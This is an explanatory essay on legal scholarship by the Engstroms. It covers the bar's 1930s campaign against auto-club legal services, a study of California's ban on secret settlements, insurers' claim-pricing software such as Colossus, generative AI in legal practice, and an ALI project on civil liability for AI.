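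Bar associations won similar cases in Ohio, Rhode Island, North Carolina and elsewhere. They also sued banks that drafted wills, unions that helped injured members, and associations that defended homeowners against foreclosure. By 1932 they had won injunctions in about eighteen suits in Cleveland alone, against organizations with a combined 80,200 members.

These cases also shifted the power to make the rules from legislatures to courts. State legislatures had often refused to define the practice of law as narrowly as the bar wanted, or had exempted popular services such as the auto clubs. So the bar turned to the courts, which declared that the power to regulate lawyers was inherently theirs. The highest court in Massachusetts even held that legislators could forbid corporations to practice law but could not permit it.

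### Money and motive

Bar leaders said they were protecting the public, but Engstrom and Stone found that they also talked openly about income. Jack Dworken, who brought several of the Ohio suits, said he was acting to help young lawyers who needed work. Richard Merrick, who led the campaign in Washington, DC, asked what chance a young lawyer had against banks, accountants and collection agencies. In 1937 the chair of a national group of junior lawyers complained that the average New York City lawyer made less than $3,000 a year while laymen took millions. He wanted their "encroachments" stamped out "by sheer force, if necessary".

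Lawyers worried about their incomes attacked the clubs, even though the clubs employed lawyers, because one salaried club lawyer could settle hundreds of cases a year that might otherwise have gone to lawyers in private practice. Lawyers in small offices also feared ending up as clerks in large companies.

In a 1932 agreement, California's biggest clubs gave up personal-injury claims. They could still handle property claims small enough for small claims court, and criminal cases in which a member would rather pay the fine than hire a lawyer. If employment by a club corrupted a lawyer's judgment, it presumably did so in small cases too. The bar could have answered that less was at stake in those cases, but its division of cases closely matched what private lawyers found profitable.

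Some bar leaders, including an Illinois official in 1937, said the campaign was meant both to protect the public and to improve the situation of lawyers. Engstrom and Stone accept that self-interest wasn't the only motive, but they have strong evidence that it was a major one.

### The consumer-protection case

A selfish motive doesn't make a rule bad, so the bar's stated reasons still need an answer. An untrained adviser who misses a deadline can cause someone to lose her home, and no disciplinary board can punish him for it. The bar objects to corporate employers because they may divide a lawyer's loyalty. A lawyer on salary at a club or a chain store may settle a client's case for too little because the employer wants it closed. The ABA repeated this argument in 2022, when its House of Delegates voted overwhelmingly to keep the ban on sharing fees with nonlawyers.

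Engstrom and Stone reply that the law already tolerates divided loyalties elsewhere, as when insurance companies employ lawyers to defend their policyholders. They also point to the United Mine Workers, whose salaried lawyer had handled almost 2,000 compensation claims in six years and recovered more than $2 million, all of which went to the miners and their families. The Illinois bar sued the union too, but could not identify any client who had been harmed. In 1967 the US Supreme Court ruled for the union on First Amendment grounds.

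Engstrom and Stone argue that the bar had every reason to produce unhappy auto club members in court and never did. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The Chicago bar considered the quality of the club's work irrelevant because the club had no right to practice law, however well it did so. The bar therefore had little reason to search for bad results. Growing membership doesn't prove that the clubs served their members well either, because few members could have known whether a better lawyer would have got them more.

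More recent evidence is mixed. Utah and Arizona began to allow some nonlawyer ownership around 2020, and a 2022 study by David Freeman Engstrom and colleagues found that the new providers did not draw substantially more complaints than conventional ones. The study covered two states and a short period. The Engstroms also cite research on medicine, which has let in outside investors. It found that hospital-acquired conditions, such as falls and infections, rose 25.4% after private equity firms bought hospitals. Most auto clubs were nonprofits, so their record can't show how investor-owned law firms would behave.

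### Did the bar create the crisis?

Engstrom and Stone also argue more broadly that the legal profession "constructed" today's shortage of legal help. By their account, the suits of the 1930s wiped out a cheap way of serving many people at once, left behind rules that make it hard to try again, and put courts in charge of those rules. So an ordinary person now has to find and pay a new lawyer for each new problem, or manage alone.

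This account doesn't easily explain what happened after the bar began to lose. Between 1963 and 1971, the Supreme Court decided four cases in favor of unions and the NAACP, and the ABA gradually loosened its rules. Today's Rule 5.4 doesn't restrict nonprofits, so most of the old clubs' legal departments would probably be lawful now. As far as Engstrom and Stone can tell, none has come back. They call this "a bit of a puzzle" and suggest that insurance, public defenders and settlement mills had taken over much of the work, or that the clubs feared another fight. But if other services had replaced the clubs, the clubs might have faded even without the bar's lawsuits.

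The auto clubs also dealt only with cars, while much of today's unmet need is in debt, housing and family law. The unions, banks and homeowners' associations handled some of those matters, but nobody knows how far they would have expanded. Engstrom and Stone concede in a footnote that many factors contributed to the crisis and that it is very hard to say which were necessary or sufficient.

Their point about courts is better supported, since judges still have the final say in most states. But legislators aren't always friendlier to reform than judges. In 2022 California's legislature shut down a group that was studying new kinds of legal provider, and the boldest changes have come from the supreme courts of Utah and Arizona.

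Rebecca Roiphe, reviewing the article for Jotwell, thought the history made current rules seem "less natural and inevitable". That seems right. Engstrom and Stone show that lawyers destroyed a working service largely to protect their incomes, which is reason enough to demand better evidence for the rules that remain. No one yet knows how much of the present shortage would exist anyway.

### AI and the monopoly

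The Engstroms discuss the current rules in *Rethinking the Lawyers' Monopoly*, a collection they edited in 2025. In their introduction, they argue that the old system has become hard to defend because so many people lack legal help and because generative AI lets someone describe a legal problem in plain language and get advice immediately.

A program could take the details of a tenant's eviction notice, tell her which defenses apply, and draft her reply to the court. In most states, it would be illegal for a human without a license to do this. The tenant was probably never going to have a lawyer, so even if the program might be wrong, as the bar can say, her realistic alternative is to write the reply herself or not answer. The Chicago motorist with a $12 claim was in the same position. The Engstroms ask whether people who already lack lawyers should lose "tech-powered help, too".

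They call change inevitable, a fairly bold prediction given the opposition they describe. Florida's highest court rejected a proposal for nonlawyer ownership, and lawyers have fought a similar plan in Texas. The book also gives reasons to doubt that looser rules would be enough. David Freeman Engstrom and Jess Lu argue in their chapter that companies selling legal software directly to the public struggle mainly because their customers have little money and may need them only once. England opened up its legal market in 2007, and Natalie Byrom reports that the results fell short of what reformers had promised.

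The reforms differ in whom they allow to provide legal services. Alaska lets a legal aid organization train and supervise local people who advise their neighbors in rural areas. Colorado and Oregon license paraprofessionals, who are roughly the legal equivalent of nurse practitioners. Arizona and Utah have gone furthest by also letting nonlawyers own law firms. For software, David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Rodriguez propose that state bars keep control of advice that one person gives another, while a new federal regulator oversees organizations that serve many people at once. Companies would then have to satisfy one set of rules instead of fifty. The introduction endorses no single plan, and one contributor, Bradley Wendel, warns that nonlawyers may struggle with the duties lawyers owe to courts and the public.

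Government agencies can also regulate AI legal help without banning it. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, finalized an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer". The agency alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The company had to pay $193,000 and stop making such claims without evidence, but it could keep selling the service.

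UPL rules are being challenged in court. Upsolve, a nonprofit known for its online bankruptcy tools, wanted to train volunteers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. A trial judge ruled in 2022 that the First Amendment protected the advice. A federal appeals court set that ruling aside in September 2025 and sent the case back for the judge to apply a less demanding test. A software company could make much the same free-speech argument. Engstrom and Stone's archival work matters in such cases because states must justify restrictions on speech, and protecting lawyers from competition is not an accepted justification.

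### Secret settlements

Opponents of nonlawyer ownership often say that reformers should first prove it is safe, which is hard while it is banned almost everywhere. The Engstroms could test similar predictions of harm about California's restriction on secret settlements because it had already taken effect.

The Stand Together Against Non-Disclosure (STAND) Act took effect on January 1, 2019, after it emerged that the film producer Harvey Weinstein had paid women he abused to keep quiet. It bars settlement terms that stop people from disclosing the facts behind a claim of sexual assault, sexual harassment or sex discrimination, once someone has filed the claim with a court or agency. The parties may still keep the settlement amount secret, and the victim may keep her name secret.

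Critics expected the law to hurt victims. Silence is worth money to a defendant, so a victim who can't promise it may get a smaller offer or none. Gloria Allred, a lawyer who has represented many women in such cases, said defendants often refuse to settle without confidentiality. Others predicted longer and nastier lawsuits.

*Shedding Light on Secret Settlements* (Engstrom, Engstrom and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 250,000 filings in the Los Angeles Superior Court from before and after the law took effect. The study compared the change in cases the law covered with the change in cases it didn't. If filings had fallen 6% among covered cases and 4% among the others, for instance, it would have attributed the two-percentage-point difference to the law. The study also included interviews with about two dozen lawyers and judges.

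Little changed. Stanford Law School's *Secret Settlement Reform* (2026), a policy brief on the study, reports a modest drop in filings, a slight rise in cases lasting more than eighteen months, and a small drop in court docket entries. Only one of the lawyers interviewed thought the law had weakened plaintiffs' bargaining position, and that lawyer estimated that it had done so in about 10% of cases.

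The researchers think the Act worked because it restricted only some secrecy. It lets defendants hide the settlement amount, which they worry would attract more claims if published. New York's version also lets the parties keep the facts secret if the victim prefers, and the researchers expect defendants to press victims into "preferring" it. They also report a "liberation effect", which is survivors' relief at being able to speak without fear of a lawsuit. The accounts behind this finding are persuasive evidence of how secrecy can affect a person, but they don't show how many people the law has helped.

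The findings on court filings are much firmer than those on money. Settlement amounts are private, so the researchers relied on lawyers' impressions, and they call this evidence tentative. Their data come from a single county and miss disputes that end before anyone files a claim, where the Act doesn't apply and a defendant can still buy silence. Some defendants may have responded to the Act by settling earlier, which could be one reason for the modest drop in filings.

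*The Impact of Banning Confidential Settlements on Discrimination Dispute Resolution* (2024) raises a further doubt about whether banning secrecy deters harassment. A ban can do so only if allegations become public, and many victims understandably don't want to go public. The Los Angeles study is good evidence that cases still settle without secrecy, but it did not measure whether harassment became less common.

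## Legal technology and AI

In her main work on legal tech (software, much of it using AI, that does or supports legal work), Engstrom examines what happens when companies build their knowledge of private settlements into their software. Because most settlements are private, an insurer knows what it has paid for thousands of neck injuries, while an injured driver knows only what the insurer has offered her.

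Engstrom came to legal technology largely through insurance. Her earlier research on settlement mills described adjusters who paid going rates. In a 2017 *Michigan Law Review* article on fraudulent claims, she described Colossus, a program that prices injury claims for insurers, as a useful defense against fraud.

In *3-D Printing and Product Liability* (2013), Engstrom asked who would pay when a product printed at home hurt someone. US law generally makes the seller of a defective product strictly liable, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. But the rule covers only those in the business of selling or distributing products, and a hobbyist who sells a few homemade items may not qualify. Engstrom concluded that in many cases nobody would be strictly liable. If home printing became widespread, she thought, much of product-liability litigation might disappear.

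David Freeman Engstrom came to legal tech from civil procedure. In *Legal Tech, Civil Procedure, and the Future of Adversarialism* (2021), he and Jonah Gelbach asked how near-future tools would shift costs and information between the two sides of a lawsuit, rather than speculating about robot judges.

The Engstroms combined these interests in *Legal Tech and the Litigation Playing Field* (2023), a chapter in a book David Engstrom edited. They predicted that, for at least the next several years, software would mostly help repeat players such as insurers and big retailers against one-shotters such as crash victims. Enthusiasts had predicted that it would let small law firms take on rich opponents. The Engstroms thought the odds were already getting worse for plaintiffs, who won 70% of the federal civil cases that reached judgment in 1985 and have won 40% or fewer in recent decades. Much of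 that fall came before the software, and the Engstroms acknowledge that some of it may reflect a change in the kinds of cases people bring.

### Document review

In a big lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of emails and files for the ones its opponent has requested. With technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers label a sample of documents as relevant or irrelevant. A program learns from the labels and sorts the rest, and the lawyers correct its results over several rounds.

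Suppose 1,000 of a company's documents are relevant, and a technology-assisted review (TAR) program flags 900 documents, of which 800 are relevant. Its recall is 80%, because it found 800 of the 1,000 relevant documents, and its precision is 89%, because 800 of the 900 documents it flagged are relevant. The evidence on TAR is disputed, but the Engstroms think it shows that a well-run system matches human reviewers on recall, beats them on precision, and costs far less.

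The two sides will then fight over who gets the savings. If the cost of reviewing a document falls from $1 to 25 cents, a judge could let the plaintiff request four times as many documents for the same money, or keep the request the same size and let the defendant keep the savings. Judges decide this under a rule that discovery must be proportional to the needs of the case. If they let defendants keep the savings, defendants can hold out more cheaply, and plaintiffs will have to settle for less.

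Technology-assisted review (TAR) may also make cheating easier. One dishonest label can hide a whole category of documents, and a small technical team can keep a secret better than the many junior lawyers who used to read every document. A judge could order the company to reveal its labels, but the law normally protects a lawyer's preparatory work, and constant disputes over the software could cancel out its savings. The Engstroms think TAR could either help or harm discovery. With good supervision, it might even make discovery more open than it was when documents were on paper.

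### Colossus

They are more pessimistic about Colossus, which came from Australia. Allstate began using it in the 1990s, and most large American property and casualty insurers have used it since.

Adjusters once relied on going rates and their own experience. Now they answer a computer program's long series of questions about the injury, the treatment, the claimant's lost wages and whether the claimant wore a seat belt. They record fault only as "clear" or "unclear" and enter the name of the claimant's lawyer. The program turns the answers into a severity score, then uses settings specific to each insurer to convert the score into a recommended range of offers. At some insurers, adjusters need a supervisor's permission to go outside the range.

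This makes two people with the same injury more likely to get the same offer, and padded claims and an adjuster's prejudices probably count for less. But the insurer controls the settings. A former Allstate claims manager testified that she was told to leave out jury awards and any settlement above $50,000 when she helped set up the Kentucky database in 1995. Other critics say that some insurers reduced the results by 10% to 20%.

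The Engstroms take their figure for the overall effect from the consulting firm McKinsey, which helped Allstate introduce its new claims program. A later McKinsey review reported reductions "in the range of 20 percent" on claims that went through Colossus. If a claim would once have settled for $10,000, the client would have kept $3,667 after the lawyer's one-third fee and $3,000 in medical bills. At $8,000 she keeps $2,333, so a 20% cut in the settlement reduces the amount she keeps by more than a third.

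Her lawyer has little reason to fight. Even if he recovered the missing $2,000, his share would be $667, which wouldn't pay for a trial. A settlement mill couldn't credibly threaten a trial anyway, and many clients can't wait. In theory, injury lawyers could refuse the low offers together, but they work in thousands of small, separate practices, and they haven't. McKinsey advised Allstate to "win by exploiting the economics of the practice of law."

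The Engstroms report contrary evidence in a footnote. In October 2010 Allstate agreed to a $10 million settlement with regulators and promised to change how it used and tuned Colossus, but the investigation had found "no systemic underpayment of bodily injury claims". McKinsey's figure and the regulators' finding could both be right, because a 20% cut is underpayment only if the old payments were fair. If Allstate had been paying for a lot of unnecessary treatment, some of those payments were too high. It's hard to say what a fair price was, because one side relied on going rates and the other on secret settings.

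The McKinsey figure also covers only Allstate, and the Engstroms' source for it is a book critical of insurers, Jay Feinman's *Delay, Deny, Defend*. It is good evidence that Allstate paid less after adopting the program, but much weaker evidence that insurers in general now pay a fifth less than they should.

### The Walmart tools and the "litigation of losers"

The chapter's last example is a set of programs that Walmart developed with the law firm Ogletree Deakins and the technology company LegalMation to handle recurring disputes, such as employment claims and falls in stores. One part drafts routine court papers. LegalMation says this work used to take a lawyer six to eight hours per case and now takes less than one hour, including review. Another part predicts how a case will end and what it will cost to fight, using facts that include who the plaintiff's lawyer is.

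A company with good predictions can settle the strong claims and fight the weak ones. Galanter described this strategy in 1974, long before there was software to carry it out. The Engstroms call the result the "litigation of losers".

Suppose ten shoppers slip in a retailer's stores and suffer similar injuries. Five have strong evidence and good lawyers, and juries would award them $100,000 each. The other five have weaker cases and would get $40,000 each. If all ten went to trial, the average award would be $70,000. But the retailer settles confidentially with the first five and tries the rest, so the public record contains only the five $40,000 awards.

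This hurts the next shopper, even if her case is strong. In several states, judges decide whether an award is reasonable partly by comparing it with past awards for similar injuries, and lawyers look at the same awards when negotiating settlements. Appeals will also come mostly from weak cases, so the precedents will tend to favor defendants.

The logic is sound, but a company can't decide alone which cases go to trial. A lawyer on a contingency fee who sees that Walmart won't make an offer may conclude that the claim is weak and drop it, in which case it never becomes a precedent. Lawyers who know that companies settle their worst cases can also treat the published awards as unrepresentative. The Engstroms acknowledge that one-shotters have some information about settlements, and that a defendant may sometimes gain by sharing what it knows to avoid a pointless trial.

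They think the skew is "almost certainly" happening already, but they don't measure it. Their information about the Walmart tools comes largely from the companies involved and from press reports, so there is better evidence that the tools exist than that they predict well. Plaintiffs with strong claims may benefit from a quick and generous settlement, while the harm falls on people who get hurt later.

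### Why judges will probably decide

The Engstroms consider three remedies and expect none of them soon. One is for legislatures and courts to change the law in plaintiffs' favor, such as by repealing caps on damages. The Engstroms doubt that voters who believe frivolous lawsuits and "jackpot justice" are common would support this. Events in 2025 mostly support their view. The governors of New York and Florida vetoed bills that would have expanded damages for wrongful death. But Montana voted to double its cap on pain-and-suffering damages in medical cases by the end of the decade, according to Mark Behrens's *2025 Civil Justice Update* (2026), a newsletter for defense lawyers.

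Another possibility is to make data on the value of claims public. Americans can't look up what a claim for a broken leg is worth, and Engstrom's own proposal for public closing statements would help to change that. The chapter nonetheless lists the idea among the unlikely ones. About half of injury claims in which the claimant has a lawyer end before anyone files a lawsuit, and when a filed case settles, the court record usually omits the amount, so there is good reason to doubt that court records could ever supply the data. These gaps are less of a problem for closing statements, which would also cover claims that settle without a lawsuit. The main obstacle to her plan is getting states to adopt it.

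The government could also build legal tech for everyone. Courts might offer document review, using their own technical staff. A public rival to Colossus is much harder to imagine because courts don't have the settlement data either, and judges would be very reluctant to appear to predict their own decisions.

That leaves judges applying the existing rules of procedure case by case, with some room to be inventive. If a company asks to move a lawsuit to a court it calls more convenient, the judge might demand to see its software's predictions for that court, to check whether the company wants the move just because it expects to win there. And if software makes discovery cheap, judges should reconsider Lone Pine orders and other devices that they justify by the cost of discovery.

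But a prediction is valuable mainly because the other side doesn't have it. When a judge makes a company share its prediction, companies have less reason to build prediction tools, so individual rulings will add up to an innovation policy that nobody planned. The Engstroms say they're "not confident" about the results. Judges may at least get more guidance from an American Law Institute project, led by David Freeman Engstrom, on high-volume civil cases such as debt and eviction. The institute's members approved four of the project's chapters in May 2026, according to the *ALI Reporter* (2026).

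### Since ChatGPT

The Engstroms wrote the chapter before generative AI spread. David Freeman Engstrom had not thought AI was powerful enough to do much for people without lawyers, but he told Stanford Law School's *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* that ChatGPT was a "lightning-bolt moment". He now saw rich potential in such programs.

The chapter had described two advantages of repeat players, technical skill and private data. The advantage in skill has shrunk considerably, since a two-lawyer firm can now buy software that reads medical records and drafts documents. YIP Institute's *The Algorithm and the Attorney* (2026), a student policy brief that draws on legal and business news, reports that investors put $60 million into Supio in 2025 and $47 million into Eve, both of which sell AI to plaintiffs' lawyers. The brief also cites research in which AI cut some litigation tasks from sixteen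 hours to a few minutes.

Injury lawyers have an unusually strong reason to adopt such tools because a contingency fee doesn't depend on how long the case takes. If software cut a twenty-five-hour case to fifteen hours, a $1,667 fee would pay $111 an hour instead of $67, and some lawyers might accept small claims they now refuse. This is probably the best reason to think the Engstroms were too pessimistic.

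Investors expect legal software to sell, but that doesn't mean clients will recover more. Defense firms can also use it to save time, and a plaintiffs' lawyer who works faster may just run a more efficient settlement mill.

Insurers' advantage in data has held up better. A plaintiff's lawyer can use a language model to summarize a client's medical records, but not to find out what Allstate paid last month for the same injury. A vendor with many plaintiffs' firms as customers could in principle pool their settlements and build a rival to Colossus. But Eve promises not to keep its customers' documents or train its models on them. This helps protect confidentiality, but each firm still learns mainly from its own cases.

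AI also creates new risks for litigants, including made-up citations. A YIP Institute writer cites a researcher's count of more than 1,200 cases worldwide involving citations that AI invented, and fears that small firms will suffer most because they have fewer people to check the work. Uber's lawyers have sought sanctions against plaintiffs in a sexual-assault case over citations that they suspected came from AI. Larger opponents make these mistakes too, and in June 2026 a Mississippi judge punished lawyers on both sides of the same lawsuit.

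The gain could be larger for people without a lawyer, but the evidence is weaker. In 2023 Margaret Hagan of Stanford gave volunteers fictional legal problems, such as an eviction notice, and watched them consult Google's chatbot Bard. Bard gave clear answers and cited correct statutes, but it also made up cases and gave phone numbers for legal aid groups that didn't exist. Current models are far better, so those errors are a poor guide to what a tenant would get today. The study also didn't test whether such advice helps people keep their homes.

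Privacy is a more lasting problem. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant could not expect his conversations with the consumer version of the chatbot Claude to stay confidential. By the same reasoning, a crash victim who tells a chatbot that her neck feels better may be creating evidence the insurer can use against her.

The forecast that damages would drift downward looks shakier. Behrens reports that companies are increasingly worried about enormous jury verdicts, which they say are becoming more frequent and more severe. A company that could reliably spot dangerous cases would settle them before trial. But the businesses expressing this worry are campaigning for limits on lawsuits, and a few huge verdicts don't show how the typical award has changed. The Engstroms' figures show a 40% fall in the median state jury award after inflation, but they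 cover only 1992 to 2005, so they can't resolve the question either.

### Liability for AI

Engstrom also has a small part in an ALI project on civil liability for AI, which addresses who should pay when AI causes injuries. The ALI's Council approved the project in October 2024. The project's reporters are Mark Geistfeld of New York University and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale.

The American Law Institute (ALI) project on civil liability for artificial intelligence covers bodily injury and property damage, but not copyright, defamation or privacy, which the ALI deals with elsewhere. In *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Geistfeld explained that there were too few court decisions to restate. The ALI is therefore writing Principles, which offer guidance mainly to legislatures, agencies and private organizations, though courts can use them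 in areas where the law is new.

If a hospital's AI system recommends a dangerous dose and a doctor follows the recommendation, the patient might blame the doctor, the hospital, the company that adapted the system for medicine, or the developer of the underlying model. If the system counts as a product, strict liability may apply. If it's a service, the patient will probably have to prove that someone was careless, which is difficult when even the developer can't fully explain the output. The project addresses both whether such systems are products and how to divide responsibility among these parties, according to *Today’s Podcast Episode* (2026), the law firm Ballard Spahr's summary of an interview with Geistfeld. Geistfeld compared the problem of proving causation to the one courts already face with drugs and toxic chemicals.

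Scholars disagree about how far strict liability for AI should go. Its supporters argue that AI companies should pay for the injuries they cause because victims will rarely be able to prove fault. Opponents reply that this would make compensation through insurance much more expensive. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* summarizes articles on this dispute, including a qualified defense of negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. The views in these articles are not ALI positions.

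The ALI has no approved text on the subject yet. Its members did not vote on the project at their May 2026 meeting. Advisers and interested members met online on June 26 to discuss a draft that only participants can read. The ALI scheduled another meeting for October 30 and plans another preliminary draft.

The American Law Institute lists Engstrom as one of about fifty advisers to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Others include judges, plaintiffs' and defense lawyers, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Advisers don't have to agree with the drafts, so the project's scope and eventual rules can't be taken as her views. The ALI's announcement quotes Geistfeld and the institute's director, Diane Wood, but not Engstrom. In Stanford's feature on AI and the law, her colleague Mark Lemley, rather than Engstrom, gives an opinion on who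 should be responsible for a chatbot's harmful advice.
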